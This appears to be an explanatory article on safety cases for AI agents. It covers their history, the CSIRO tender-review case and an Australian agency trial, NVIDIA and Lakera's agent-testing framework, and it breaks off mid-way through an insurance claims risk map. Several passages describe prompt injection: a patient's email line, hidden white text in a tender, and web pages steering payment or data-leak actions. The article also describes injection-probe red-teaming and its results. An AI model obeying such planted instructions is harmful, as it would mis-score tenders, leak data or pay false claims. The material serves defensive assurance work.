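# Safety cases for AI agents in regulated industries: mapping risks, monitoring and responding to incidents

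## What a safety case is, and what changes when the system is an AI agent

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft, railways and oil platforms, usually before a high-stakes decision such as starting up a reactor. In England, makers of hospital software write them too. Researchers and AI companies have recently begun to work out what a safety case for AI would look like. AI agents are AI systems that pursue a task over several steps and act through tools, such as databases, email or payment systems. They are among the hardest systems to write a safety case for.

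A safety case has three parts. The claim is what its writer asserts. The evidence is the facts the writer relies on, such as test results or inspection records. The argument has to explain why those facts are enough to support the claim.

In a safety case for a stepladder in a school library, the claim might be that the ladder is safe enough for one adult of up to 100 kilograms to use on the library's level floor to change light bulbs. The argument is that people get hurt on stepladders when the ladder breaks, slips or tips over, so if each of these is unlikely enough, the claim holds. The evidence is the maker's load test, last month's inspection of the rubber feet, and a record that the caretaker knows not to stand on the top step. A worn rubber foot is a hazard, meaning a condition that can lead to harm, and the inspection is a control on it. The chance that the caretaker still overreaches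 and falls is residual risk, the risk that remains with the controls in place.

The claim is deliberately narrow. It does not cover the gravel car park, so anyone who wants to use the ladder there needs a new case. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) treat scope as a separate component of a safety case, along with the objective that defines "safe enough". They also presume that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise. The objective can be a number. Their sketch of a case for a general-purpose AI model treats a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing 1,000 deaths as unacceptable. British safety law instead requires an operator to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, as the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) explains.

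### Where the practice comes from

British safety cases began in the nuclear industry. *Regulatory reform*, a history by the consultancy Risktec, traces them to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965. After disasters at chemical plants in Flixborough, England (1974) and Seveso, Italy (1976), new laws extended the practice to other sites with major hazards. The public inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform then led to a formal requirement for safety cases offshore.

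Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, compared six British industries that use safety cases: cars, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. They describe a shift from an older approach to regulation, in which the regulator wrote detailed technical rules and the company showed that it had followed them. Critics objected that a company could do so without understanding its own risks, and that fixed rules held back new technology. Under the newer approach, the regulator sets goals and the company has to show, in its own way, that it has met them. Buhl and colleagues see that flexibility as a large part of the appeal for AI, which changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

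It also means that somebody has to check the argument, usually independent assessors. This is a form of third-party review, in which people outside the organisation responsible for a system examine the system or its safety case.

Under a nuclear site licence, an operator must produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation leaves the format open, but it expects the operator to identify hazards systematically, set the limits within which the plant may run, and specify the maintenance and inspection needed to keep the case valid. The case is meant mainly for the operator. The Piper Alpha inquiry likewise said in 1990 that a safety case should first assure the people who run the system that it is safe, and then satisfy the regulator.

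Sujan and colleagues report the criticism that safety cases became a tick-box exercise and so contributed to accidents. People associate this criticism most with the RAF Nimrod that caught fire in mid-air in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2017) recounts the accident in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

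### Software that already needs one

Two standards cover health IT in England, including electronic patient records and software that supports clinical decisions. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to produce a clinical safety case report and a hazard log, which is a running list of hazards and their controls (Shahidipour, 2026, *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*). DCB0160 places a matching duty on the hospital, GP practice or care provider that puts the software to use, since a records system that is safe in one hospital may confuse staff in another. AI regulation divides duties in the same way between the provider, which supplies an AI system, and the deployer, which puts it to use.

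Both standards date from 2009, and the versions in force are from 2018. The online entry for DCB0129, NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), still listed it as active in August 2026. Health bodies are required only to "have regard to" the standards, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. A stronger duty to comply came into force in July 2025, and since February 2026 the law has also allowed such a duty to apply to IT suppliers, but both changes will probably have a practical effect only when NHS England revises the standards. The consultation on that revision, NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026.

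NHS England accepts that the current clinical safety standards do not adequately address the risks of AI, and all 11 focus groups it held in 2025 named gaps in coverage, including AI governance. A hospital that brings in an AI agent could therefore write exactly the safety case the standards call for and still miss some of the most important hazards.

### Documents that resemble a safety case

Organisations that use AI already produce plenty of paperwork about risk, some of which is easily mistaken for a safety case. A risk register, for example, lists what could go wrong, usually with a score and the name of someone responsible. The school's register might list falls from the ladder as a medium risk, with the caretaker responsible. That entry is useful, but it gives no reason to think the ladder is safe.

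A model card is a developer's short description of an AI model's purpose, test results and known limits. It describes the model in general, so it cannot establish that the model is safe in a particular clinic.

A compliance checklist records that people took certain steps. Buhl and colleagues distinguish this from a safety case, which has to be about outcomes. Knowing that a company tested its system with the best available methods doesn't tell a reader what the tests found or whether the result was good enough. A certificate records a decision to approve a system, but someone who has only the certificate cannot tell which assumptions to recheck when something changes. Any of these documents can still serve as evidence in a safety case.

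### AI agents and how they go wrong

An AI agent takes actions itself, whereas an ordinary chatbot produces text and a person decides what to do with it. For example, a clinic might use an agent to manage its appointments. When a patient emails to ask for a later slot, the agent reads the email, checks the diary, moves the booking and replies. Each action it takes through outside software, such as checking the diary or sending the reply, is a tool call. The full record of its steps in one task is a trajectory.

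The clinic's agent can fail in the ways all software fails. It is also open to prompt injection, which is text in a message, document or web page that makes an agent follow instructions its operator did not give. A patient might end an email with a line telling the scheduling agent to move them to the front of the queue. The agent might well do it, because the model receives the clinic's instructions and the patient's email as a single stream of text and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart.

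Data leakage is the disclosure of information to someone not entitled to it. It can happen without an attacker, for example if a man writes in to ask when his sister's appointment is and the agent tells him.

Unsafe generalisation is behaviour that was acceptable in training or testing but does harm in different conditions. Suppose the agent cancels any booking that a patient fails to confirm by email within two days. This frees up slots at the city clinic where the developers tested it. At a rural clinic where many patients seldom read email, it cancels the appointments of people who meant to come. The software works just as it did in the test, but the developers didn't test it at a clinic like the rural one.

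### Why agents are harder to argue about

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the conventional safety case, which works from the top down. Engineers build the system to a precise specification and identify its hazards with established techniques. They split the main claim into smaller claims about components and back each with tests or proofs. The system gives the same output for the same input, and the completed case holds until the next design change or round of certification.

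This has mostly worked well in aviation. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check that the system met its safety requirements. The problems arise earlier, in deciding what those requirements should be. Their example is the two fatal Boeing 737 crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

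Both stages are hard with AI. Nobody understands a trained model well enough to verify what it will do in every circumstance. The company that trains a general-purpose model also does not know where its customers will use it, so the people who build applications with it have to analyze the hazards. They know the setting best, but they know less about the model than the company that trained it.

Some hazards come to light only late. Developers discover what a model can do after they have trained it, and Lee and colleagues give prompt injection as an example of behaviour that emerges only under conditions close to real use. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for the British nuclear regulator, concludes that hazard analysis is very difficult because current AI applications generally lack a specification of expected behaviour and their decision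 process is opaque. It adds that testing can only partly make up for this. Any list of an agent's hazards is therefore provisional, and the safety case needs a way to add to it after release.

The same model can also be safe in one system and dangerous in another, because its behaviour depends on the wording of its instructions, the documents it retrieves and the tools it can reach. If the clinic's agent can only edit the diary, a prompt injection can at worst disrupt the diary. If the agent can also send email, the same injection could send patients' names to a stranger. The old evidence no longer covers the system, even though the model hasn't changed. This is why Adelard recommends analysing the whole system before the AI component. Bloomfield and Rushby point to American aviation, where the regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers but never software on its own.

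Aircraft software stays frozen after certification, but many AI applications run on another company's model, which that company may update without notice. Adelard largely sets aside systems that keep learning during operation, because a safety case for one would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe, which is likely to be infeasible. A deployer whose supplier can replace the model at any time faces much the same problem, unless the contract fixes the version.

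An agent can also take actions that nobody can undo. The clinic can restore a cancelled booking, but it cannot take back an email that disclosed a diagnosis. Detecting that mistake an hour later does not prevent the disclosure, so the check has to come before the tool call goes through. The standard way to do this in critical systems is to use a guard, a separate, well-tested component that keeps a less trustworthy one within limits. In nuclear plants, for example, guards enforce limits on pressure and temperature without needing to sense the core in detail. A guard could stop the clinic's agent from emailing any address that does not appear in a patient's record. A guard for the content of the emails would be much harder to build, because no simple rule separates a helpful reply from a harmful one.

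The standard of comparison can also be unreliable. Lee and colleagues note that people often judge an AI system against the human or automated process it replaces, which nobody formally certified. A clinic may want to argue that its agent makes no more mistakes than its receptionists did, but have no record of how many mistakes the receptionists made.

Older safety cases already handle probabilities, human operators and systems that drift over time, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. With AI, however, more remains unknown when the system is approved. They therefore propose a safety case that its owners keep updating. They offer reusable templates for this, which they tried on a government system for evaluating tenders.

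### What a case for an agent should contain

Few regulators require a document called a safety case for an AI agent, and it has no settled format. The contents below are based on what nuclear and health regulators expect, adapted to the weaknesses of agents. The example is the clinic's appointment agent.

- The scope and the permitted actions. The agent may move and confirm routine appointments for adults. It may not give medical advice or open clinical notes.
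- The versions of the model and of every connected tool, together with the agent's standing instructions. The evidence applies to that combination only.
- The hazards, task by task. A convenient form is a risk map, a table that links each task of an agent to the ways it can cause harm, the controls, the tests and the risk that remains.
- The controls, with a reason to expect each one to work. A member of staff might have to approve any batch of more than ten cancellations.
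- The tests and their results, failures included. Some of the tests should come from a red team: people who attack a system with its owner's interests or the public's in mind, to find its weaknesses.
- The residual risk, with the name of whoever accepted it and their reasons.
- The monitoring. Runtime monitoring means checking an agent's actions while it works, with the power to alert, block or stop. A safety performance indicator is a live measurement tied to a claim in the safety case, with a limit that triggers review. The clinic could track the share of cancellations that patients dispute.
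- The incident plan: who switches the agent off, how staff run the diary by hand in the meantime, who tells the patients, and which trajectories to preserve.
- A named owner with the authority to stop the agent. DCB0129 has a comparable role in the clinical safety officer, whom every manufacturer must appoint.
- The conditions that withdraw approval, such as a new model version, a new tool or a new group of patients. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues has a condition of this kind: the case allows for a stated amount of improvement in the model's capabilities, and beyond that the developer must prepare a new one.

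A clinic that has filled in all ten still needs an argument that connects them. Suppose it claims that its agent will not disclose patients' details to the wrong person. Disclosure to an outsider would require an email to an unknown address, which the guard blocks whatever the model does. The guard would let through an email to the wrong patient, because that address is in the records. There the clinic relies on the red team's failure to trick this version of the model. When the supplier releases a new version, the argument about outsiders still holds but the red team's result no longer applies, so the clinic knows which tests to repeat before it switches the agent back on.

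## A worked safety case: the AI reviewer of government tenders

When a government buys goods or services, it often invites suppliers to submit tenders, which officials score against set criteria. Typically, two officials score each tender independently. If their scores differ, they discuss the difference or a third person helps settle it. Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at Data61, the digital research arm of Australia's science agency CSIRO, wrote a safety case for a pilot in which an AI model replaced one of the two officials. Their document has the structure of a full safety case, but the published evidence supports only a small part of its claim.

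The pilot used GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. For each tender, the model received the submission, the scoring rubric and the relevant policy documents, and produced an assessment with written justifications. The developers chose not to train it on past tenders. A model trained on past decisions would have learned to copy them, so its agreement with human reviewers would have been weak evidence of sound reasoning.

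### The claim, the arguments and the evidence

A tender has no correct score to look up, only scores that people have given, and these vary. Lee and colleagues therefore make a marginal safety claim, which compares a new system with the one it replaces. They claim that, on the relevant measures, evaluating tenders with the AI is at least as safe, fair and reliable as it was when people did all of the work.

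They define marginal risk as a difference:

marginal risk = R(AI + human) − R(human + human)

R stands for risk along nine dimensions: performance, reliability, safety, security, fairness, privacy, compliance, cost and resilience. A negative result means the new pair of reviewers carries less risk than the old one.

Two arguments support the claim. The comparative argument is that the new process is no worse, because reviews by the AI and a human were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, while reviews by two humans averaged 3.0%. The marginal risk is therefore −0.2 percentage points. The threshold argument is that the 2.8% rate is below an acceptance limit of 5%, with 95% confidence.

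The evidence comes from a trial on 200 synthetic tenders, which the developers prepared using historical scoring rubrics. Both pairs scored all 200 under the same protocol, with each reviewer working independently. The analysts estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, or resampling the results many times to see how much they vary. Lee and colleagues conclude that the government can safely adopt the AI reviewer, and recommend that it keep monitoring agreement and fairness.

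They considered a third argument, that two human reviewers are the right standard of comparison, but left it out because procurement policy already accepts that arrangement. That acceptance doesn't show that the arrangement works well, because a government can accept a procedure for decades without measuring its results.

### Checking the numbers

With 200 tenders, a different result on a single tender would have moved either rate by 0.5 percentage points, more than twice the 0.2-point gap between them. The trial therefore gives no reason to think that the AI pair is more consistent than the human pair. The claim requires only that the AI pair is not much worse, which the trial could still show.

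Whether it does depends on what "inconsistency" means, which Lee and colleagues do not define. It might be the share of tenders on which two reviewers disagreed. In that case, 2.8% of 200 is 5.6 tenders, which cannot be a single count but could be an average over several runs. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the range of true rates that fit a sample, then runs from about 1.3% to 6.1%, so its upper end is above the 5% limit. A one-sided test, used to check only whether the rate might be too high, gives an upper bound of about 5.4%, also above the limit. At the same observed rate, the trial would have needed about 380 tenders to bring the whole two-sided interval under 5%.

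Inconsistency might instead mean the average gap between two reviewers' scores, for example 2.8 points on a scale of 100. The uncertainty then depends on how widely the gaps vary, and nobody can calculate it without the raw data. An average could also hide serious disagreements. If the reviewers gave identical scores to 190 tenders and differed by 56 points on the other ten, the average gap would still be 2.8.

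The 5% limit has a separate problem. The method resembles a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. They decide in advance on the largest loss they will accept and compare it with the measured difference between the treatments. Lee and colleagues start out with this kind of test, but they compare the limit with the AI pair's own rate, 2.8%, instead of the difference between the pairs, which was −0.2 points.

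If inconsistency is measured as a share of tenders, the correct comparison passes easily. Assuming the two sets of results are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 3.5 points better to 3.1 points worse, well within the limit of 5. But 5 points is a very generous limit for a difference, since it would let inconsistency rise from 3% to 8%, and Lee and colleagues give no reason for choosing it. A limit of one point would be more persuasive, and meeting it would take about 1,500 tenders at the same rates.

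### What consistency leaves out

The formula for marginal risk has nine dimensions, but Lee and colleagues report a figure for only one aspect of one of them, the consistency of decisions, which belongs under reliability. The evaluators also measured fairness and the quality of the model's justifications, but Lee and colleagues do not report those results, so no published figure supports the conclusion that the new process performs as well or better on fairness. There is also no rule for combining the nine differences. An AI reviewer could easily be cheaper but less fair, and somebody would have to decide whether that counts as "no worse".

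Consistency is also a poor measure of good judgement. Two reviewers can agree because both prefer polished writing or a familiar company name. GPT-4o learned from human writing, so it may well share some of the reviewers' prejudices even though it never saw their past decisions.

The safety case would also have to specify whether the remaining human reviewer scores before or after reading the model's assessment. In the trial, the reviewers scored independently, but Lee and colleagues describe the system as assisting the human reviewer with structured assessments and justifications. If that person reads the model's assessment before scoring, the two will probably agree more often, but their agreement will mean less because the second review is no longer independent.

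Synthetic tenders make a trial easier to run and avoid exposing suppliers' confidential documents. But real suppliers want to win, and one could hide white text on a white page telling the model to award full marks, an attack known as prompt injection. A trial on 200 tenders without such text would not show whether the attack works. Lee and colleagues' method for comparisons of this kind includes adversarial "games", in which people or other AI systems try to make the reviewer fail, but they report no results from any.

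At one point the paper describes the evidence for this safety case as "potential", and the case is best read as a demonstration of the paper's method.

### A similar trial on real applications

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which runs a government-wide panel of IT suppliers, has tested a very similar design. The panel attracts around 20,000 applications, and two staff members independently rate each supplier's account of its past work from one to five. Ratings within one point of each other count as agreement. According to iTnews' *DTA trials AI to assist Digital Marketplace application reviews*, the agency had a language model rate 268 past applications. The AI agreed with a human 84% of the time, while two humans agreed 81% of the time. The average gap was 0.76 points between the AI and a human, and 0.92 between two humans.

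The difference of three percentage points is about eight applications, and its margin of error is about six points, again assuming the two sets of results are independent. The agency planned to repeat the test on 6,448 applications, which would cut the margin to just over one point. The two human raters disagreed on 19% of applications, whereas the human pair in the tender trial had an inconsistency rate of 3%. This gap may reflect different definitions more than different reviewers, which is another reason to state the definition.

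Even with more data, a model could score well on agreement by always giving a middle rating, if human ratings cluster in the middle of the scale. Suppose the humans gave only twos, threes and fours. A model that answered "three" every time, without reading the applications, would count as agreeing with them 100% of the time. The DTA also measured correlation, which would reveal this problem because it checks whether the model gives high ratings to the same applications as people do, but iTnews doesn't report the figure.

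The agency's design also includes controls that a safety argument could rely on even if the model is mediocre. *DTA exploring AI use in tender evaluations* (Pollock, 2025) reports that the AI may not mark an application as unsuccessful or judge value for money. Staff set its score aside if it differs significantly from the human's, or if the case study is rated unacceptable. A second human then reviews the application, and if the disagreement persists, the chair of the evaluation decides. The agency worked with Data61 on the research and said AI-assisted evaluation would begin in February 2026.

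These controls catch disagreements between the AI and the human, but not cases where both make the same mistake, because nobody else compares the scores with the application before it reaches the official who approves it. The agency could measure this risk by sending a random sample of the applications on which they agree to a second human. If the second human often disagrees with their scores, the AI is a weaker check than the person it replaced.

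### The building blocks

Lee and colleagues built their method from a review of 112 studies of safety cases and related arguments. They found that studies often included claims that a system was no worse than some baseline without establishing how safe the baseline was. At most a tenth of the studies linked their claims to monitoring after release.

Their response was a taxonomy, a classification of the parts from which people can assemble a case. Claims come in three groups:

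- Assertion-based claims state that a system is safe, either outright or compared with another system. The tender claim belongs here.
- Constrained claims state that it is safe within certain limits, such as text documents from registered suppliers.
- Capability-limited claims state that it cannot do the harmful thing, either because someone has removed its access or because the model itself is unable or unwilling.

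The items in the last group have to be checked in different ways. An engineer can inspect a block on the model's internet access, but testers have to probe the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, and that tendency may change with the next version.

The arguments include barrier arguments, where one safeguard catches what another misses; root-cause arguments, where investigators explain a past failure and show that they have removed its cause; and appeals to compliance with a standard. The seven families of evidence include ordinary tests, comparisons, expert judgement, mathematical proofs and records from live use. The categories overlap on purpose because a real case usually combines several.

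### The four patterns

Lee and colleagues then combine these parts into four patterns, each for a problem that AI systems often raise.

Discovery by testing is for systems whose hazards nobody can list in advance. The owner makes a claim limited to a particular use, tests widely, and treats each new failure as a hazard to explain and fix. For example, testers might find that the tender model gives higher scores to longer submissions. They would work out why, change the instructions so that it scores each criterion separately, and measure whether the effect has fallen below a limit. They would also add a check to detect the effect if it comes back.

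Lee and colleagues chose the second pattern, comparison without a right answer, for the tender case. The complete pattern needs three kinds of measurement: how stable the scores are when someone rephrases the question, how well the system performs on controlled tasks, and how well it holds up in the adversarial games. The published result is of the first kind only.

When the system is updated, the safety case follows the continuous change pattern, and its claim becomes that the system remains acceptably safe after that update. The owner shows that the update followed a set procedure and could be reversed, that the new version does no worse than the old one, and that its safety performance indicators stay within their limits.

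One of the tests in this pattern is too easy to pass. Lee and colleagues ask for "no statistically significant degradation" compared with the previous version or an alternative system. A small test will rarely detect a real difference, so the less an agency tests, the more likely its update is to pass. Small losses can also accumulate. If each of ten updates makes the model one point worse, every comparison with the previous version may pass while the total loss reaches ten points. It is safer to compare every version with the original human pair and to require evidence that any loss is small.

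The last pattern handles several numerical limits at once. The agency might require an inconsistency rate below 5% and also cap how far the AI's scores for small firms can fall below those of human reviewers. A model could meet one limit and miss the other. The agency therefore has to decide before testing which limits are absolute and how it will combine the rest. Otherwise, it will be tempted to favour whichever limit the model met.

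### When the model changes

If the agency replaces GPT-4o with a newer model, it can reuse the parts of the safety case that do not depend on the model.

| Part of the tender case | What to do when the model changes |
|---|---|
| Claim and acceptance limits | Keep them, and do not loosen them to suit the new results |
| Scores from the human reviewers | Reuse them if the criteria and tenders are the same |
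| Scores from the AI | Run the new model on the same tenders, and on some it cannot have seen in training |
| Tests for hidden instructions and unfair scoring | Repeat them in full |
| Use of a second human after a disagreement | Keep it, but check how often staff will now need it |
| Approval | Have the responsible official accept the new residual risk |

The human reviewers scored independently of the AI, so their scores remain valid after an update and the comparison is easy to rerun. Knowing when to rerun it is harder, since the supplier may not announce an update. An agency that cannot fix the version in its contract could run the same few dozen tenders through the model every week and investigate if the scores shift.

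### A reviewer without tools

The tender reviewer is barely an AI agent. It reads documents and returns an assessment, and Lee and colleagues do not describe it making any tool calls. If an injected instruction succeeds, the worst immediate result is a bad score, which a human may catch. The safety case could have explicitly claimed, under an existing category in the taxonomy, that the system cannot contact suppliers or open other files, with its configuration as evidence.

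Suppose the agency connects the reviewer to its contract database, its email and the procurement system, so that it can check a supplier's history, ask for missing documents and record the final score. A hidden instruction in one supplier's tender could make the reviewer look up a competitor's confidential prices and email them to that supplier. The reviewer might also record a score that triggers a rejection letter before anyone has checked the score. Its scores could be as consistent as before, so a trial that measured only scores would miss both failures.

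The case would then need evidence about the agent's actions as well as its judgements. Testers would have to examine the agent's full sequence of actions, since it can reach a reasonable score after opening a file it should not have opened. The agency would have to limit what each tool can do, decide which actions need a person's approval first, and plan for any it cannot reverse.

### Starting from the whole system

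*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a structure that makes such omissions easier to notice. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case considers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and equity, and is open about the trade-offs. An integrated case connects the social, ethical and technical arguments so that readers can trace one to another. A grounded case follows established safety practice, which includes paying attention to context and matching effort to the risk.

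The argument starts with the use of the system and works down to the model. For tenders, the first questions would be whether it is acceptable to use AI at all, who benefits, and who is harmed by its mistakes. One answer to the last two is that the government saves staff time, while a small company may lose a contract it deserved.

The next level is the whole procurement process, including the human reviewer, the person who settles disagreements, and any right to complain. One hazard here is that a capable small firm loses because it writes badly. The agency could reduce that risk by not letting the AI reject anyone and by giving unsuccessful suppliers feedback they can challenge.

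The hazard also leads to a requirement that the model score submissions on what they offer, not on how well they read. Testers could check this with pairs of submissions that make the same offer, one written well and the other badly. In such a safety case, the 2.8% figure would be evidence for one requirement near the bottom, and readers could see how many other requirements still lacked evidence.

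The structure does not make the evidence easier to collect. *What's Your Context*, by the York researchers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), applies the BIG argument to general-purpose AI in safety-critical settings, such as conversational assistants in clinics. It acknowledges that established assurance methods do not always cover the way such models are developed.

### The criticism from safety science

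*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by the same three researchers (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), criticises how AI developers and AI safety researchers use safety cases for advanced general-purpose models. The work it criticises includes the framework by Buhl and colleagues and a slightly earlier one in *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024). Habli also led the work on the BIG argument, so the criticism is not independent support for that argument.

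Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that much of the AI work concentrates on the moment of release, when a developer argues that a finished model is safe because tests did not find dangerous behaviour. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start a safety case when development starts and maintain it until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, not merely because the aircraft did not crash in tests.

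They also object to some of the arguments. In one published template, a claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning for why the evidence is sufficient. They also find too little of the routine work of safety engineering: identifying hazards, removing those that developers can remove, reducing the others, and recording who accepted what remains. They warn that without this work, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made.

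If the critics are right, the field also loses part of its justification for using safety cases. AI researchers often recommend them because other industries have used them for decades, but Feakins and colleagues argue that this history provides little support if the AI version leaves out the methods those industries relied on.

The AI researchers have a good answer on timing. An aircraft designer usually knows how a decision about a wing will affect its strength, but nobody can predict from the choice of training data exactly what a large model will be able to do, so the argument has to rely more on tests of the finished model. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many quantitative methods from older industries to struggle with such unpredictable systems. The early frameworks were also realistic about what they could deliver. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues set out sixteen possible arguments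 and rated them on whether developers could make them soon, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would work for very powerful AI. No argument got the top rating on all three.

This explains why developers depend so heavily on late tests. But with ordinary care they can already write an argument for each claim and keep a hazard log, so the same reason doesn't excuse leaving either out.

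The agency behind the tender pilot is in a different position from either group. It cannot write a full history of GPT-4o's development, because it cannot reconstruct how OpenAI trained the model, but it can write one for its own system, starting with the decision to use AI for this task. The DTA made one such decision before its trial when it reviewed procurement policy and AI ethics guidelines and ruled out letting AI assess applications alone, according to iTnews. That decision would be an early entry in a hazard log, recording a risk that the agency removed by design before it had any test results.

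## Mapping an agent's tasks to its risks: NVIDIA's framework

An organisation that keeps a hazard log for an AI agent needs a systematic way to fill it. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, published in November 2025, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security company Lakera AI describe a method for finding an agent's hazards and testing controls on them. They try it on NVIDIA's own research assistant.

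Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject, since NVIDIA sells hardware and software for AI and Lakera sells security for AI systems. But several of their results are unflattering to the assistant, and they have published the records of 10,796 runs, so outsiders can check the work.

The framework covers part of a safety case. It helps an owner list hazards, test for them and choose controls, but it sets no limit on acceptable risk and contains no argument that a particular agent is safe enough for a particular use.

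### Why they test the whole system

Developers usually test a model by sending it prompts and examining its replies. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this misses much of what can go wrong once the model has tools, memory and data. A small error can grow into a harmful action, and behaviour that is harmless in a chatbot can do damage in an agent. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to plan the day efficiently, and it cancels a doctor's appointment to make room for work.

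They also consider the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the standard way to rate software flaws, insufficient for agents. It rates flaws in individual pieces of software well enough, but an agent can turn a weakness in one component into harm through another. For example, a search tool might fetch a web page with hidden instructions, and the model might then follow them and send money with a payment tool, even though both tools worked as designed.

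For similar reasons, NVIDIA's framework lists accidents and attacks together. This suits a safety case because a customer whose records reach a stranger suffers the same harm whether someone stole the records or the agent mixed up two names.

### The risk categories

The framework sorts risks by whether they arise in the tools, the model, the memory and storage, or the system as a whole. It then rates their impact as low, medium or high. Choosing the wrong tool is a low-impact risk. Medium-impact risks include leaks of personal data and memory poisoning, in which false information enters the agent's stored memory and affects its later work. High-impact risks include harmful chains of tool calls and manipulation of the agent's permissions.

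An insurer or hospital could use the list as a starting point for its own, but it shouldn't copy the ratings, because the right rating depends on the agent. One table lists prompt injection as low-impact, while another lists tool misuse through prompt injection as high-severity. Either can be right, since a successful injection might add a strange paragraph to a research report or empty an account. The second table also lists incorrect decision-making as low-severity, which makes little sense for an agent that decides whether people get paid.

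### How the method finds and scores risks

Testers who check only an agent's final output can't tell why a prompt injection attack failed. If they plant a document with hidden instructions among the files the agent searches and the attack fails, the model may have resisted the instructions, or the search may never have returned the document. In the second case, an attacker whose document ranked higher in the search could still succeed.

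Ghosh and colleagues avoid this problem with "injection probes", which insert the malicious text at a chosen point inside the system, such as between the search tool and the step that summarises the results. Evaluation probes then check the output of each later step, so testers can see where the attack weakens or grows. For each scenario, a "threat snapshot" lists the entry point, the attacker's aim, the places to measure and the scoring rule. People write the first attacks for each scenario, and Lakera's software generates variations.

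This shortcut treats a malicious document as having already reached the model, so the scores leave out the chance of its getting there. That overstates the danger for a research assistant that searches the web, but it is a fair assumption for an agent that handles claims or applications, because anyone can send it a document.

Each result gets a score from 0 to 1. Some scenarios need only a search for a particular phrase, but in most, a second AI model judges the result and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. In a data leakage test, for instance, the assistant scored 0.5 if it put the attacker's link in its report and 1 if it also added the user's details to the link.

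The researchers compared the judge with human reviewers on 99 final reports. The scores matched exactly 76.8% of the time and were within half a point of each other 98% of the time. The judge's average was 0.27 and the humans' was 0.30, so the published scores may be slightly too low.

Ghosh and colleagues call these figures risk scores, although they define risk as a combination of likelihood and severity. The scores measure only how far an attack achieved its aim, so an irrelevant phrase in a report and a false statement about a medical treatment can both score 1. Anyone using the method in a safety case still has to add an assessment of severity.

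### The trial on a research assistant

The AI-Q Research Assistant searches a user's documents and the web, drafts a summary, refines it and writes a report. It follows a fixed sequence of steps and does not choose its own tools, which makes it easier to test than most agents. The trial covered a medical topic, using 43 papers about cystic fibrosis, and a financial topic, using 92 documents, mostly company reports.

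The team wrote 22 scenarios, paired each with 21 attacks and ran every pair five times, because the same input can produce different results. Measuring at three steps in each of the 2,310 runs produced 6,930 scores. The scenarios cover nine risk categories according to the text, but the tables list eight. The table that assigns scenarios to categories also leaves out two of the 22, including the data leakage test described above. Such omissions are easy to make, which is a good reason to link every test to a named risk.

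When the attack was in the user's own request, the average score rose only slightly between the first summary and the final report, from 0.42 to 0.44. When it was in a retrieved document, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.17, apparently because each round of rewriting discarded some of the planted text. Ghosh and colleagues say that the last two steps reduced this risk by 68% and 65%, but those reductions would have left a score of about 0.04. The figures fit if 68% and 65% are the shares that remained, so each step removed only about a third.

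Averages also hide rare successful attacks. At least one attack succeeded in 19 of the 22 scenarios. An average of 0.17 might be tolerable for a report that a person will read before acting, but an agent that can disclose a medical file needs a stricter standard, because one successful attack is enough to do the harm.

The team then tried some controls. In four scenarios where the assistant had inserted unrelated links or text, they told the model not to. The average score fell by about half, but each scenario still had at least one fully successful attack.

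In a separate experiment, they sent the assistant 2,200 harmful research requests. The share that succeeded fell from 24.0% (about 530 requests) to 3.7% (about 80) after they added rules to the assistant's instructions and installed a guard model, a small AI model that screens text for harmful content. These requests came directly from the user, so we can infer little from the result about how well the defenses work against instructions hidden in documents.

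The assistant's tools could only search, and the team did not test accidental failures. An organisation whose agent makes payments can therefore use the method, but the scores would not apply to its agent.

### A risk map for an insurance agent

Suppose a home insurer introduces an agent for small claims. The agent reads the claim form, photos and supporting documents, looks up the policy, and emails the claimant. It can pay up to £500 without approval, and staff handle anything larger. The risk map in the table below covers three of the agent's hazards. A real map would have many more rows.

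| Task | Data and tools | How harm enters | Harm | Control | Test | Residual risk | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a claim and pay it | Claimant's documents; payment tool | A document contains hidden instructions to the agent | The insurer pays a false claim | **Limit:** one payment per claim, up to £500, only to the account on the policy. **Detect:** filter on incoming documents | A red team submits such documents, and testers count the payments | A dishonest policyholder obtains up to £500 per claim | Head of payments |
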